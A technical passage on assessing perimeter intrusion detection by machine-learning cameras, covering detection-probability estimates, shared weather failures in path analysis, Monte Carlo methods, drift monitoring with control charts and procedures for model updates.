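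Byrum and colleagues reject the habit because they want values to reflect actual performance instead of a lower threshold. But they also prefer values that come from enough tests to reach 95 percent confidence, which supports using the lower bound. When there are too few tests, they recommend reporting a low value, a high value and a best estimate. In their notional example, a sensor that failed 5 of 16 tests gets a low value of 0.44, a high value of 0.86 and a best estimate of 0.67. All the best estimates in the example match the posterior mean under a uniform prior, which is 31/32, or 0.97, for 30 detections in 30 tests. Byrum and colleagues don't say which of the three values belongs in the calculation, though their objection to thresholds favours the best estimate.

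The choice matters more on a path with several sensors, because the miss probabilities multiply. This table assumes sensors of different kinds that really do fail independently, each with a record of 30 out of 30:

| Value entered for each sensor | Intruders who pass one sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share, 1.00 | None | None | None |
| Best estimate, 0.97 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 33,000 |
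| Demonstrated value, 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The observed share is clearly too high, since no sensor is perfect. The demonstrated value is too low, because using it means assuming that every sensor is as bad as its test allows. With two sensors, a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives a probability of more than 99 percent that the pair does better than the table's 1 in 100. Entering 0.90 for every sensor that passed also hides differences that the site has paid to measure, such as the difference between 300 detections out of 300 and 30 out of 30.

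The most sensible practice is to calculate P_I with the best estimates of detection probability, then repeat with the lower bounds and report both. For a learned sensor, each value has to come from test crossings under one condition with one model version. Byrum and colleagues suggest giving the current year's tests 60 percent of the weight and the previous year's 40 percent. If the vendor updated the model in between, that average would mix two versions and would not estimate the detection probability of either.

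### Monte Carlo versions of EASI

The third option is to enter a distribution for each P_D instead of a single value. A computer draws a value for every sensor, calculates P_I, and repeats this thousands of times. From the resulting spread, the analyst can state how likely the true P_I is to be at least a given value. Byrum and colleagues do this for overall effectiveness, P_E, using notional data. They give a 50 percent probability that the true value is at least 0.89 and a 95 percent probability that it is at least 0.75.

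In an early version from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014), Terao and Suzuki derived each P_D from the sensor's signal strength, noise and alarm threshold, added a distribution for human error in passing on the alarm, and ran 5,000 trials of a hypothetical attack past ten barriers. A group at Texas A&M University then extended the approach to many paths. In *MAPPS*, Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher (2019) found that the average P_I alone may mislead, and that analysts should also examine the low end of the distribution.

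In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulations for each of several adversary strategies at a hypothetical institute. Their script drew a P_D for each protection layer from a normal, a Poisson or a uniform distribution. With normal draws and no insider, P_I averaged 0.86 for an adversary who chose a path at random and 0.83 for one who knew the site well enough to take the weakest path. The standard deviations were 0.06 to 0.07, so uncertainty about the sensors had a larger effect than the adversary's choice of path. An insider who disabled detection and delay elements lowered the 0.83 to 0.73. The choice of distribution made almost no difference.

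In this version the critical detection point could move from one simulation to the next. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026) report in *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* that this gives a wider spread of P_I than fixing the point.

These tools improve on a single number, but they don't account for shared failures if they draw each sensor's value separately. Setiawan's 2018 thesis, whose abstract is published by NSSPI, the nuclear security centre at Texas A&M, found that P_I rises linearly with P_D, as the formula implies, because each P_D appears in it only to the first power. If the draws are independent and the times don't depend on them, the average P_I therefore depends only on the average of each P_D, so the random draws give the same average as the hand calculation, with a spread around it.

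The notional cameras show how drawing conditions separately for each sensor overstates P_I. Each camera has a P_D of 0.98 in easy conditions, which hold 90 percent of the time, and 0.18 on wet nights. If an analyst enters exactly this distribution and the program draws from it separately for each camera, 18 percent of runs put one camera in a wet night and the other in easy conditions during the same attack. Both cameras get a wet night in only 1 percent of runs, and the average P_I is 0.99. If the program draws the weather once per attack and applies it to both cameras, both get a wet night in 10 percent of runs, and the average P_I is 0.93.

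Byrum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is real randomness, such as the weather at the time of an attack. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fixed quantity, such as the model's true P_S on wet nights. Cameras running the same model share both. If a test of 30 crossings happened to overestimate P_S, the estimate is too high for every camera, so the program should draw the uncertain P_S once per model and condition, and add separate draws only for local differences such as range and camera angle.

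### The notional site again

Cameras 1 and 2 stand before the critical detection point, and the guards always receive the message. Three calculations from the same test records give:

- Independent cameras: 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.99
- Weather shared by both cameras: 1 − (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²) = 0.93
- Intruder who waits for a wet night: 1 − 0.82² = 0.33

In the three cases, 1, 7 and 67 out of 100 intruders get past both cameras. If the guards win 80 percent of the fights they reach in time, P_E is 0.79, 0.75 and 0.26, respectively.

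An analyst who has only a calculator can get the second figure from EASI by changing one entry. Camera 2 detects about 32 percent of the intruders that camera 1 missed, so it goes into the formula as 0.32 instead of 0.90:

P_I = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.93

Paired crossings measure this conditional probability directly. In the invented test of 300 pairs, camera 2 detected 10 of the 30 intruders that camera 1 missed, a probability of 0.33.

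The 0.93 is an average. P_I is 0.9996 on 90 percent of occasions and 0.33 on the rest, and Setiawan and colleagues advise analysts to examine that low end. Even 0.33 holds only if the cameras miss independently on a given wet night. If the model fails on the same people at both cameras, P_I is 0.18. P_I also depends on which P_D the analyst enters. The invented wet-night test, with 5 detections in 30 crossings, supported a P_D of only 0.07 at 95 percent confidence, which gives a P_I of 0.14 for two independent cameras.

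Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, faced the same problem with adversaries who might switch off an alarm through a computer network before breaking in. One method entered an expected P_D for the alarm. If a fence alarm has a P_D of 0.3 and the network keeps hackers out 25 percent of the time, the alarm gets 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The other method set the alarm's P_D to zero, calculated the path, and only then allowed for the chance that the hacking fails. Gordon and Wyss preferred the second method because it showed when the adversary would switch from a purely physical attack to a combined one. The first method's results were sometimes higher than the second's and sometimes lower, so it wasn't reliably cautious. A P_D of 0.90 for a camera whose P_D is actually either 0.98 or 0.18 is the same kind of expected value.

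In a design study by Sandia and Cornell University, *A Stochastic Programming Approach to the Design Optimization of Layered Physical Protection Systems*, Brown, Jones and colleagues (2017) gave three notional sensors a P_D for each of eight scenarios, varying the time of day, whether there was rain or snow, and whether the intruder could degrade the sensors. The second sensor has an average P_D of 0.64 and the third 0.61, but in its worst scenario the second falls to 0.30 and the third only to 0.47. A buyer who looks at averages would choose the second, which is also cheaper and raises fewer nuisance alarms. When Brown and colleagues optimized site designs by computer using the averages, the resulting designs did poorly in the worst scenario.

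### Delay on one route, radar on another

Suppose the notional site has a second route to the target. The original north route has cameras 1 and 2 before the critical detection point and camera 3 after it. The south route has a single camera before that point, running the same model. The site can afford two improvements. On the north route it strengthens a door, which delays the intruder long enough for an alarm from camera 3 to be in time. On the south route it installs a radar beside the camera. The radar misses 4 percent of intruders in easy conditions and 14 percent on wet nights, and within each condition its misses are independent of the camera's.

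| P_I by route | All sensors independent | Averaged over the weather | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, before | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| South, before | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| North, with delay | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| South, with radar | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Before the improvements, the south route is the weakest in every column. Afterwards, an analyst who assumes independence still finds the south route weakest, by a tiny margin, and would probably spend the next budget there. In the other two columns, the north route is now the weakest, by a wide margin on wet nights. The north has more timely cameras than before, but they all run the model that fails in the rain.

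Adding delay can be worthwhile, but on this route it brought in a third sensor with the same weakness. Installing a radar on the north route instead of the stronger door would have raised the route's wet-night P_I to 1 − 0.82² × 0.14 = 0.91, giving the whole site a P_I of 0.89.

The alarm threshold affects the result through response time as well as through P_D. Brown and colleagues add three delays to the guards' response time: the alarm's wait in the operator's queue, the time to assess it, and a lag for operators who no longer trust the system. If a more sensitive setting causes so many nuisance alarms that detection at camera 2 leaves the guards too little time to respond, only camera 1 counts on the original north route. The site is then worse off unless the new setting has greatly improved detection at camera 1.

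### A calculation an analyst can repeat

With two conditions and fixed times, the arithmetic fits on a page. A real site needs a short program, and the steps are:

1. List the conditions that stay the same throughout one attack, such as light, rain, the intruder's clothing and way of moving, and the model version. Record how often the natural ones occur, and mark those that the design basis threat allows the adversary to choose.
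2. For each sensor and condition, enter the best estimate of P_D from crossings in that condition. Where paired crossings exist, also enter the probability that each camera detects an intruder whom the earlier cameras missed.
3. Start a simulated attack by drawing one set of conditions for the whole path. Draw the uncertain P_S of each model once, then the travel and response times.
4. Move the intruder along the path. At each sensor, draw a random number to decide whether it raises the alarm, using the conditional value if earlier cameras have missed. At the first alarm, check whether the guards can still arrive in time.
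5. Repeat at least 10,000 times for each route and each set of conditions, and record P_I separately for each. At a P_I of 0.33, that many runs give a typical sampling error of about half a percentage point.
6. Average over the conditions the adversary cannot choose. Over those the adversary can choose, and over the routes, take the lowest value.
7. Run everything again with lower confidence bounds, and once more on the assumption that cameras with the same model always miss the same person.

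The sixth step requires most of the judgement, because the design basis threat may not make clear whether the adversary can wait for rain.

Large sites need software to find the weakest route, and the search can rely on independence too. Brown, Jones and colleagues (2014) explicitly assume independent detections in *Multi-layered Security Systems for Force Protection*. Their algorithm starts at the target and works outwards, keeping the best known route for the intruder from each point. At each step it multiplies the new sensor's miss probability by that of the rest of the route to the target. This is incorrect for sensors that share the weather, but it still works within a single condition if the sensors are independent there. An analyst can run the search once for dry days and once for wet nights, and compare the two weakest routes.

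Whoever enters the values should also check that they agree across routes. In the tables of Andiwijayakusuma and colleagues, the same inner fence has a P_D of 0.90 on one path and 0.80 on another. Their results also show why the analysis needs to search for the weakest path. An adversary who picked the element with the lowest P_D at every layer faced a P_I of 0.94, while the weakest of the 240 paths had a P_I of 0.88, because the low-P_D choices took longer.

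### Combat simulations

The simplest way to include shared failures in the combat simulations that Byrum and colleagues recommend for commercial plants is to simulate wet nights and dry days as separate scenarios. If the weather varies at random within one scenario, a batch of 300 runs contains only about 30 wet nights, too few for precise estimates. Byrum and colleagues already warn against averaging P_E over different scenarios, because the adversary can choose among them, and ask that each scenario meet the site's standard on its own.

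They also warn against drawing a perimeter as one line with a single probability of detection and assessment, because this hides weaknesses in individual sensors. Learned sensors add another reason to avoid this, since the simulation can make cameras that run the same model fail together only if its input identifies those cameras.

Brown and colleagues compared their hand-calculated P_I with results from Dante, a combat simulation, and the two differed by 1 to 2 percent. Agreement like this is a good check on the arithmetic but weak evidence that either result is right, because it doesn't test the P_D values, which an analyst normally supplies to both.

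How much P_D matters depends on the site. Byrum and colleagues show two notional analyses of which inputs explain the variation in P_E. In one, the guards' chance of hitting their targets explains about half of the variation, and adding P_D at the perimeter raises the share to 73 percent. In the other, no detection probability is among the leading inputs. Such an analysis should vary the P_D of all cameras with the same model together. Varying them one at a time would make each look unimportant, because the other cameras could still detect an intruder it missed.

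Some sites adjust the inputs until the simulation matches the results of live exercises, a practice Byrum and colleagues call inappropriate. A P_D estimated from test crossings should not be changed even if the simulated guards do worse than the real ones did.

### What to state beside the number

A decision-maker who reads "P_I = 0.94" cannot tell whether it covers a wet night. Byrum and colleagues ask for a scoping agreement before the work starts, which sets out the reason for the assessment, the threat, the targets, any changes since the last one, and every performance value that comes from an assumption instead of a test. The final result needs a similar list. For the improved notional site it might read:

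| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | P_I of 0.45 on the weakest route (north) on a wet night; 0.94 averaged over the weather |
| Model version | Exact identity of the model file and tracking software, the same on all cameras |
| Alarm threshold | Score of 0.50 or more in at least 3 of 10 frames, with the nuisance alarm rate and camera settings at the time of testing |
| Conditions | Easy conditions and wet nights tested; snow and dense fog not tested |
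| Tactics | One person on foot, five ways of crossing, able to wait for rain; tampering with the video signal not tested |
| Input values | Best estimates; with lower bounds for the cameras, the wet-night P_I is 0.20 |
| Dependence assumption | Cameras miss independently within each condition; if they always miss the same people, the wet-night P_I is 0.18 |
| Expiry | One year after the tests, or at any change to the model, threshold or camera settings |

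The lowest P_I that the design basis threat allows should come first and the average second, because readers tend to remember the first number. Path analyses leave out the entry on dependence more often than any other, and here dependence accounts for a drop from 0.45 to 0.18.

An expiry date has some precedent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), a training text, advises repeating the evaluation every year or at another regular interval. A date alone is not enough for a learned sensor, because a vendor can replace the model soon after the report is signed.

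## Keeping the estimate valid after installation

A measured P_S describes a sensor during the weeks of the test. Any later change in its real performance is called drift. A site rarely notices drift as it happens, because almost nobody except its own testers crosses the zones as an intruder would. To keep using the figure, the site has to know what can change the sensor's performance, repeat some crossings on a schedule, and retest after certain events.

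### Four causes of drift

Concept drift is the machine learning term for a change in the data that a model receives, or in the link between the data and the right answer. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, sorts drift by speed into abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring. At a secured site, the speed determines whether a yearly test is likely to catch the change.

| Cause | How it usually arrives | Example |
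|---|---|---|
| Scene and season | Gradually, and again every year | Warm ground behind a thermal camera, tall grass, snow |
| Camera ageing and movement | Slowly, or at once after a knock | Dirty lens, fading infrared lamp, sagging mount |
| Threshold change by an operator | At once | A stricter setting after a windy week |
| Model update | At once, on every camera that receives it | A vendor's new version |

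A small movement of the camera can leave part of the zone uncovered. Suppose a camera is mounted four metres up and the top of its picture just reaches the far end of a 100-metre zone. If the mount sags by one degree, anyone more than about 70 metres away is out of view. A tester who always crosses at the middle of the zone will not detect this loss.

Staff who change a threshold often have an understandable reason. Security Today's *Outsmart the Outdoors* (2010) describes facilities with hundreds of nuisance alarms a week, where officers come to distrust the system and may lower its sensitivity or turn the alarms off. In the invented figures for camera 1, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 cuts nuisance alarms from 1.5 a day to one every five days. The operator sees this improvement but not the accompanying drop in P_S from 0.90 to 0.78.

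### Seasonal loss in thermal cameras

The best evidence on seasons comes from one thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift* (2021), collected 298 hours of its video over eight months. They trained two person detectors on 100 pictures from February, the coldest month, and tested them on 100 pictures from each of three other months. The scores are average precision for people, with a box counting as correct if it overlaps the annotator's by at least 50 percent:

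| Detector and training pictures | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5, February and March | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

One reason for the loss is that a thermal camera shows differences in temperature, and a person who is brighter than the ground in winter can be darker than it in summer. But warm weather is not the whole explanation, because the loss was already as large in April, when the temperature averaged only 4.5 °C, as it was in August.

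Retraining with 100 pictures from a week in March helped in every month. Some of that gain probably came from doubling the number of training pictures, since the January scores also rose and January resembles February. Both detectors did slightly better after training on pictures from a single day than on pictures from the whole month, which doesn't support Nikolov and colleagues' conclusion that more varied training data made the models more stable.

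*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public competition that repeated the exercise with far more annotated video from the same camera. The winning team, which trained on February, scored 0.41 in January, 0.26 in July and 0.48 in September. A site that tested only in January and September would have missed this recurring drift. The score can't be converted into a P_S because it covers bicycles and vehicles as well as people and requires accurate boxes, but it does show that better detectors still lost more than a third of their score in summer.

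*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) is a successor dataset that includes temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip. All of this work covers one kind of camera and scores single images. There seem to be few measurements of how a perimeter sensor's P_S, calculated from crossings, changes over a year.

Sandia's trials of video analytics are closer to the conditions a site faces. Norman's *Assessment of video analytics for exterior intrusion detection applications* (2012) measured one device's probability of detection and logged its nuisance and false alarms over six months between September 2010 and April 2011. Norman found that modern analytics were much less prone to nuisance alarms than older ones and better at detection. The trial did not cover summer, when the Danish detectors performed worst. Ringler and Hoover's earlier Sandia study, *Evaluation of Commercially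 Available Exterior Digital VMDs*, compared thirteen video motion detectors and also reported both detection and nuisance alarms. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia helps small security company thwart thieves*, an engineer named Furgal explains that each vendor's product behaves differently, and that testers have to observe this behaviour for many months to get usable statistics.

### The two test programmes in Regulatory Guide 5.44

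The NRC describes two acceptable ways to keep testing a perimeter sensor after installation.

Somebody crosses every segment once a week, and the system should detect every crossing. Guards may do this on their patrols, in a different order each week, after telling the alarm stations. The guide calls this an operational test, and it shows little more than that the sensor still works. At least twice a year, the site also runs the 30-crossing performance test on each segment.

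Under the second programme, the weekly crossing is itself a performance test. The tester crosses at the segment's most vulnerable place, using an approach likely to get through. If the sensor detects at least 50 of the year's 52 crossings, it needs no further test that year. Testing may not end on a miss, and after three misses the site discards the accumulated results and starts again. Both programmes also require a performance test after a sensor has been repaired or out of action. The NRC's 2023 draft keeps both programmes and adds that sites should hold the records for at least three years.

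Fifty detections in 52 crossings support a P_S above 0.90 with 90 percent confidence, or above 0.88 with 95 percent confidence, so the second programme falls slightly short of the guide's 90/95 goal. The chance of at least 50 detections in 52 crossings is 10 percent for a sensor with a true P_S of 0.90, 51 percent at 0.95, and 91 percent at 0.98.

The yearly total can also hide a bad season. A camera that detects 98 percent of intruders for 44 weeks and 80 percent during eight weeks of summer still has a 54 percent chance of passing.

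For a learned sensor, the second programme is probably the better starting point because it spreads the crossings over the whole year's weather and light. The first gives a more precise estimate on two dates but almost no information about the time between them. A site that uses the first programme should at least hold one 30-crossing test in the season when it expects the camera to perform worst.

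### How long a drop goes unnoticed

Suppose camera 1 has a P_S of 0.95 and an unnoticed change lowers it to 0.80. With one crossing a week, the chance that the next eight weeks all bring detections is

0.80^8 ≈ 0.17

The first miss comes five weeks after the drop on average. It is weak evidence of a drop, since a healthy camera with a detection probability of 0.95 also misses a crossing about every 20 weeks. Under the second programme, the site has to act only at the third miss, which comes 15 weeks after the drop on average.

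The first programme requires corrective action after any miss. On a perimeter of 20 segments with a P_S of 0.95 each, that means one miss a week on average, and staff may start to treat misses as routine. The half-yearly test would almost certainly expose a camera whose P_S had dropped to 0.80, since such a camera detects all 30 intruders only about once in 800 tests. But if the drop comes at a random time, the next half-yearly test is 13 weeks away on average.

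### Pooling segments that share a model

Twenty segments that run the same model produce 20 crossings a week. If an update lowers P_S from 0.95 to 0.80 on all of them, the expected number of misses rises from one a week to four. A site could investigate whenever it sees four or more misses in a week. If P_S is still 0.95, that happens in 1.6 percent of weeks, or about once in 14 months. After the drop, the probability of it happening is 59 percent in the first week and 93 percent within three weeks.

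Pooling works for causes that all the cameras share, such as an update, but it hides local causes. Suppose a sagging mount lowers one segment to 0.20 and the other 19 stay at 0.95. The pooled P_S falls only to 0.91, and the four-miss rule takes 18 weeks on average to trigger, although that segment's record would show about four misses in five weeks. The site therefore needs a count for each segment and a count for each model version.

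Sandia's DMA can watch a whole site as one zone, but Horowitz points out that ground, sunlight and wind vary along a real perimeter, so the NRC would probably want tests of individual segments. The pooled crossings also need to be spread over different people, days and ways of moving.

### Control charts

A control chart accumulates small pieces of evidence that a rate has changed. The type called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits this task. It resembles Wald's sequential test, except that its score cannot fall below zero and it never declares the sensor good. To watch for a drop from 0.95 to 0.80, the tester compares how likely each result is at the two values:

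- A miss is four times as likely at 0.80 as at 0.95 (0.20 / 0.05).
- A detection is 0.84 times as likely (0.80 / 0.95).

In logarithms, one miss counts about as much as eight detections, so the score rises by 8 for each miss and falls by 1 for each detection. It starts at zero and never drops below zero, and the tester investigates when the score reaches a limit. With a limit of 10, a miss takes the score to 8, five detections bring it down to 3, and a second miss takes it to 11, which triggers an investigation. If ten detections had followed the first miss, the score would have returned to zero, and the second miss would have raised it only to 8.

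| Crossings on the chart | Limit | Average time to react to the drop | Average time between false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, one a week | 10 | 11 weeks | 86 weeks |
| One camera, one a week | 20 | 22 weeks | About 500 weeks |
| 20 cameras with one model, 20 a week | 30 | Under 2 weeks | About 156 weeks |

The last row assumes that all 20 cameras drop together. With one crossing a week, a drop takes a long time to notice whatever limit is chosen. A site that needs to notice a drop in a single camera within a month has to make more crossings at that camera.

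CUSUM charts can also miss real changes. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) combined the method with a correction for drift and tested it on about 990 faults in 45 motors. Even in data without drift, it missed 61 of the faults and raised nine false alarms. Correcting for drift is also risky for an intrusion sensor, because if the chart's baseline keeps updating, a slow decline in performance becomes part of the baseline. The baseline should stay fixed at the assessment's value of 0.95.

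### Signals that need no test intruder

Test crossings are expensive, so sites look for warning signs in data the cameras already produce. In *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data*, a study of firewall logs, Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2021) note that many methods retrain a model when its accuracy falls, which requires quick access to correct labels that are rarely available. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, survey methods that work without labels by comparing recent data with older data and reporting differences.

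For a camera, the data could be the picture's brightness and contrast, the position of fixed objects such as fence posts, or the distribution of the model's scores. If Camera 1's average score for shadows and animals rises from 0.20 in March to 0.35 in June, the site should find out what changed. The position of the fence posts is probably the most dependable signal, since they should not move.

Nikolov and colleagues tested a signal of this kind. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, on the February video. Its rebuilding error grows as pictures become less like those from February. Combined with temperature, humidity and the time of day, the error indicated a change on 5 March. This was a useful early warning, because in the later competition the organisers' YOLOv5 detector had lost only 7 percent of its January score by March, but a third by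 April.

The main weakness of such a signal is that it measures change in the pictures, and two detectors can respond to the same change very differently. In the same experiment, the rebuilding error tracked the performance of every model tested except Faster R-CNN, which lost the most performance.

An ordinary week also has no intruders, so its scores show only how the model responds to things like foxes and rain. A model can stop recognising crawling people while its scores for foxes stay the same. Scores also shift with the seasons every year, whether or not P_S changes, as Ramanan and colleagues found with seasonal data in general. A site needs at least one full year of scores before it can tell an unusual June from a normal one.

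Patrols allow a partial check with little extra effort. Site logs show when guards and maintenance crews walk through a zone, so staff can count how often the model scored them above the threshold. These people are upright and often wear bright jackets, so the count doesn't measure how well the model detects stealthy intruders. But if the model starts to miss guards and crews, staff can discover a serious problem within days.

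### What an update requires

A learned sensor's vendor may want to improve the model every month. A careful site would treat each new version as a different sensor and handle it in six steps:

1. Freeze the installed version. The vendor cannot change it remotely, and the site regularly checks a code calculated from the model file, which changes if the file does.
2. Replay a regression set, a fixed collection of recorded crossings, through both versions and compare the results crossing by crossing.
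3. Run the new version in the background for some weeks. It receives live video and logs its decisions, but only the old version raises alarms.
4. Make fresh crossings, which both versions score.
5. Release the new version on some cameras first.
6. Keep the old version, its threshold and its settings ready to restore.

The second step matters because an average can improve while one kind of intruder becomes easier to miss. Suppose the regression set has 500 crossings, 100 of them crawls:

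| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Crawls detected, of 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Other crossings detected, of 400 | 365 | 390 |
| All detected, of 500 | 450 | 460 |

The vendor can truthfully announce that overall detection rose from 90 to 92 percent, but path analysis would use the figure for crawls, which fell from 85 to 70 percent.

A site can use the replay to reject a new version but not to approve one, because the recordings hold only past scenes. Approval requires new crossings, and 30 in each of 20 zones, at five minutes each, take 50 hours. Testing twelve updates a year this way would take 600 hours, so most sites should accept perhaps one a year and decline the rest. Urgent security patches to the surrounding software are an exception. If the replay returns exactly the same scores after the patch, the model's decisions have not changed, and a few crossings are enough to check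 the path from camera to alarm station.

Staged release works only with a rule for returning to the old version. The site might decide beforehand to restore the old version if the new one misses at least two of its first ten crossings. A version with a P_S of 0.80 would trigger this rule 62 percent of the time, and one with a P_S of 0.98 less than 2 percent of the time. After a rollback, the old version's test results are valid again only if the site also restores its threshold and camera settings.

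### Why one test set wears out

Choosing the best of several versions inflates its score on a regression set, just as it does in live tests. These are the averages for 100 recorded crossings if every version has a true P_S of 0.90 and the versions miss different crossings:

| Versions tried | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 92.5% |
| 20 | 95.2% |

If the versions tend to miss the same crossings, the inflation is smaller. Training on the test set can cause much more inflation. Suppose the developer learns which ten crossings the model missed, adds those videos to the training data and returns a version that detects all 100. The zero-miss rule would support a P_S of 0.97, but the model may only have memorised the ten videos, and its P_S against new intruders could still be close to 0.90.

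According to Johansen and colleagues, the organisers of the Danish competition released the final test data only a few days before the end and allowed each participant three entries, to limit improvement by trial and error. In the development phase, 17 teams had sent in 267 entries for the single-day track. A site can take a similar approach by giving the vendor one set of crossings to work with and keeping another that the vendor never sees. It should record every use of the second set and retire it after a few uses, because only fresh crossings are certain not to have been used in training.

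### Which changes reopen the assessment

Not every change justifies a new path analysis. This list is a reasonable starting point:

| Event | What the site should do |
|---|---|
| Patch that leaves replayed scores identical | A few crossings from camera to alarm station |
| Camera replaced, moved or refocused | 30 crossings in that zone, then compare P_S with the value in the assessment |
| New fence, building, lighting or planting in view | Retest the zones that see it |
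| Threshold or compression changed | New P_S and new nuisance alarm count, then recalculate P_I |
| New model version | All tactics and conditions, paired crossings, then a new path analysis |
| Control chart signal that fresh crossings confirm | Extra guards at once, then a new path analysis |
| Change in the design basis threat, or a newly known weakness in the detector | New search by a red team, then a new path analysis |

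The same drop in P_S can lower P_I by very different amounts on two routes. Suppose that, in easy conditions at the improved notional site, an update lowers the camera model's P_S from 0.98 to 0.80. On the south route, where a radar stands beside the camera, P_I falls only from 0.999 to 0.992. On the north route, all three timely cameras run the model, so if they miss the same people, P_I falls from 0.98 to 0.80.

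An analyst can calculate in advance, for each route, the lowest P_S that keeps P_I at the level the site requires. That value is a better basis for the control chart than the 0.80 in the example. If P_I on the north route becomes too low once P_S is below 0.90, the chart has to detect a drop from 0.95 to 0.90. This takes many more crossings than detecting a drop to 0.80, and the site may find it cheaper to install a radar on that route too.
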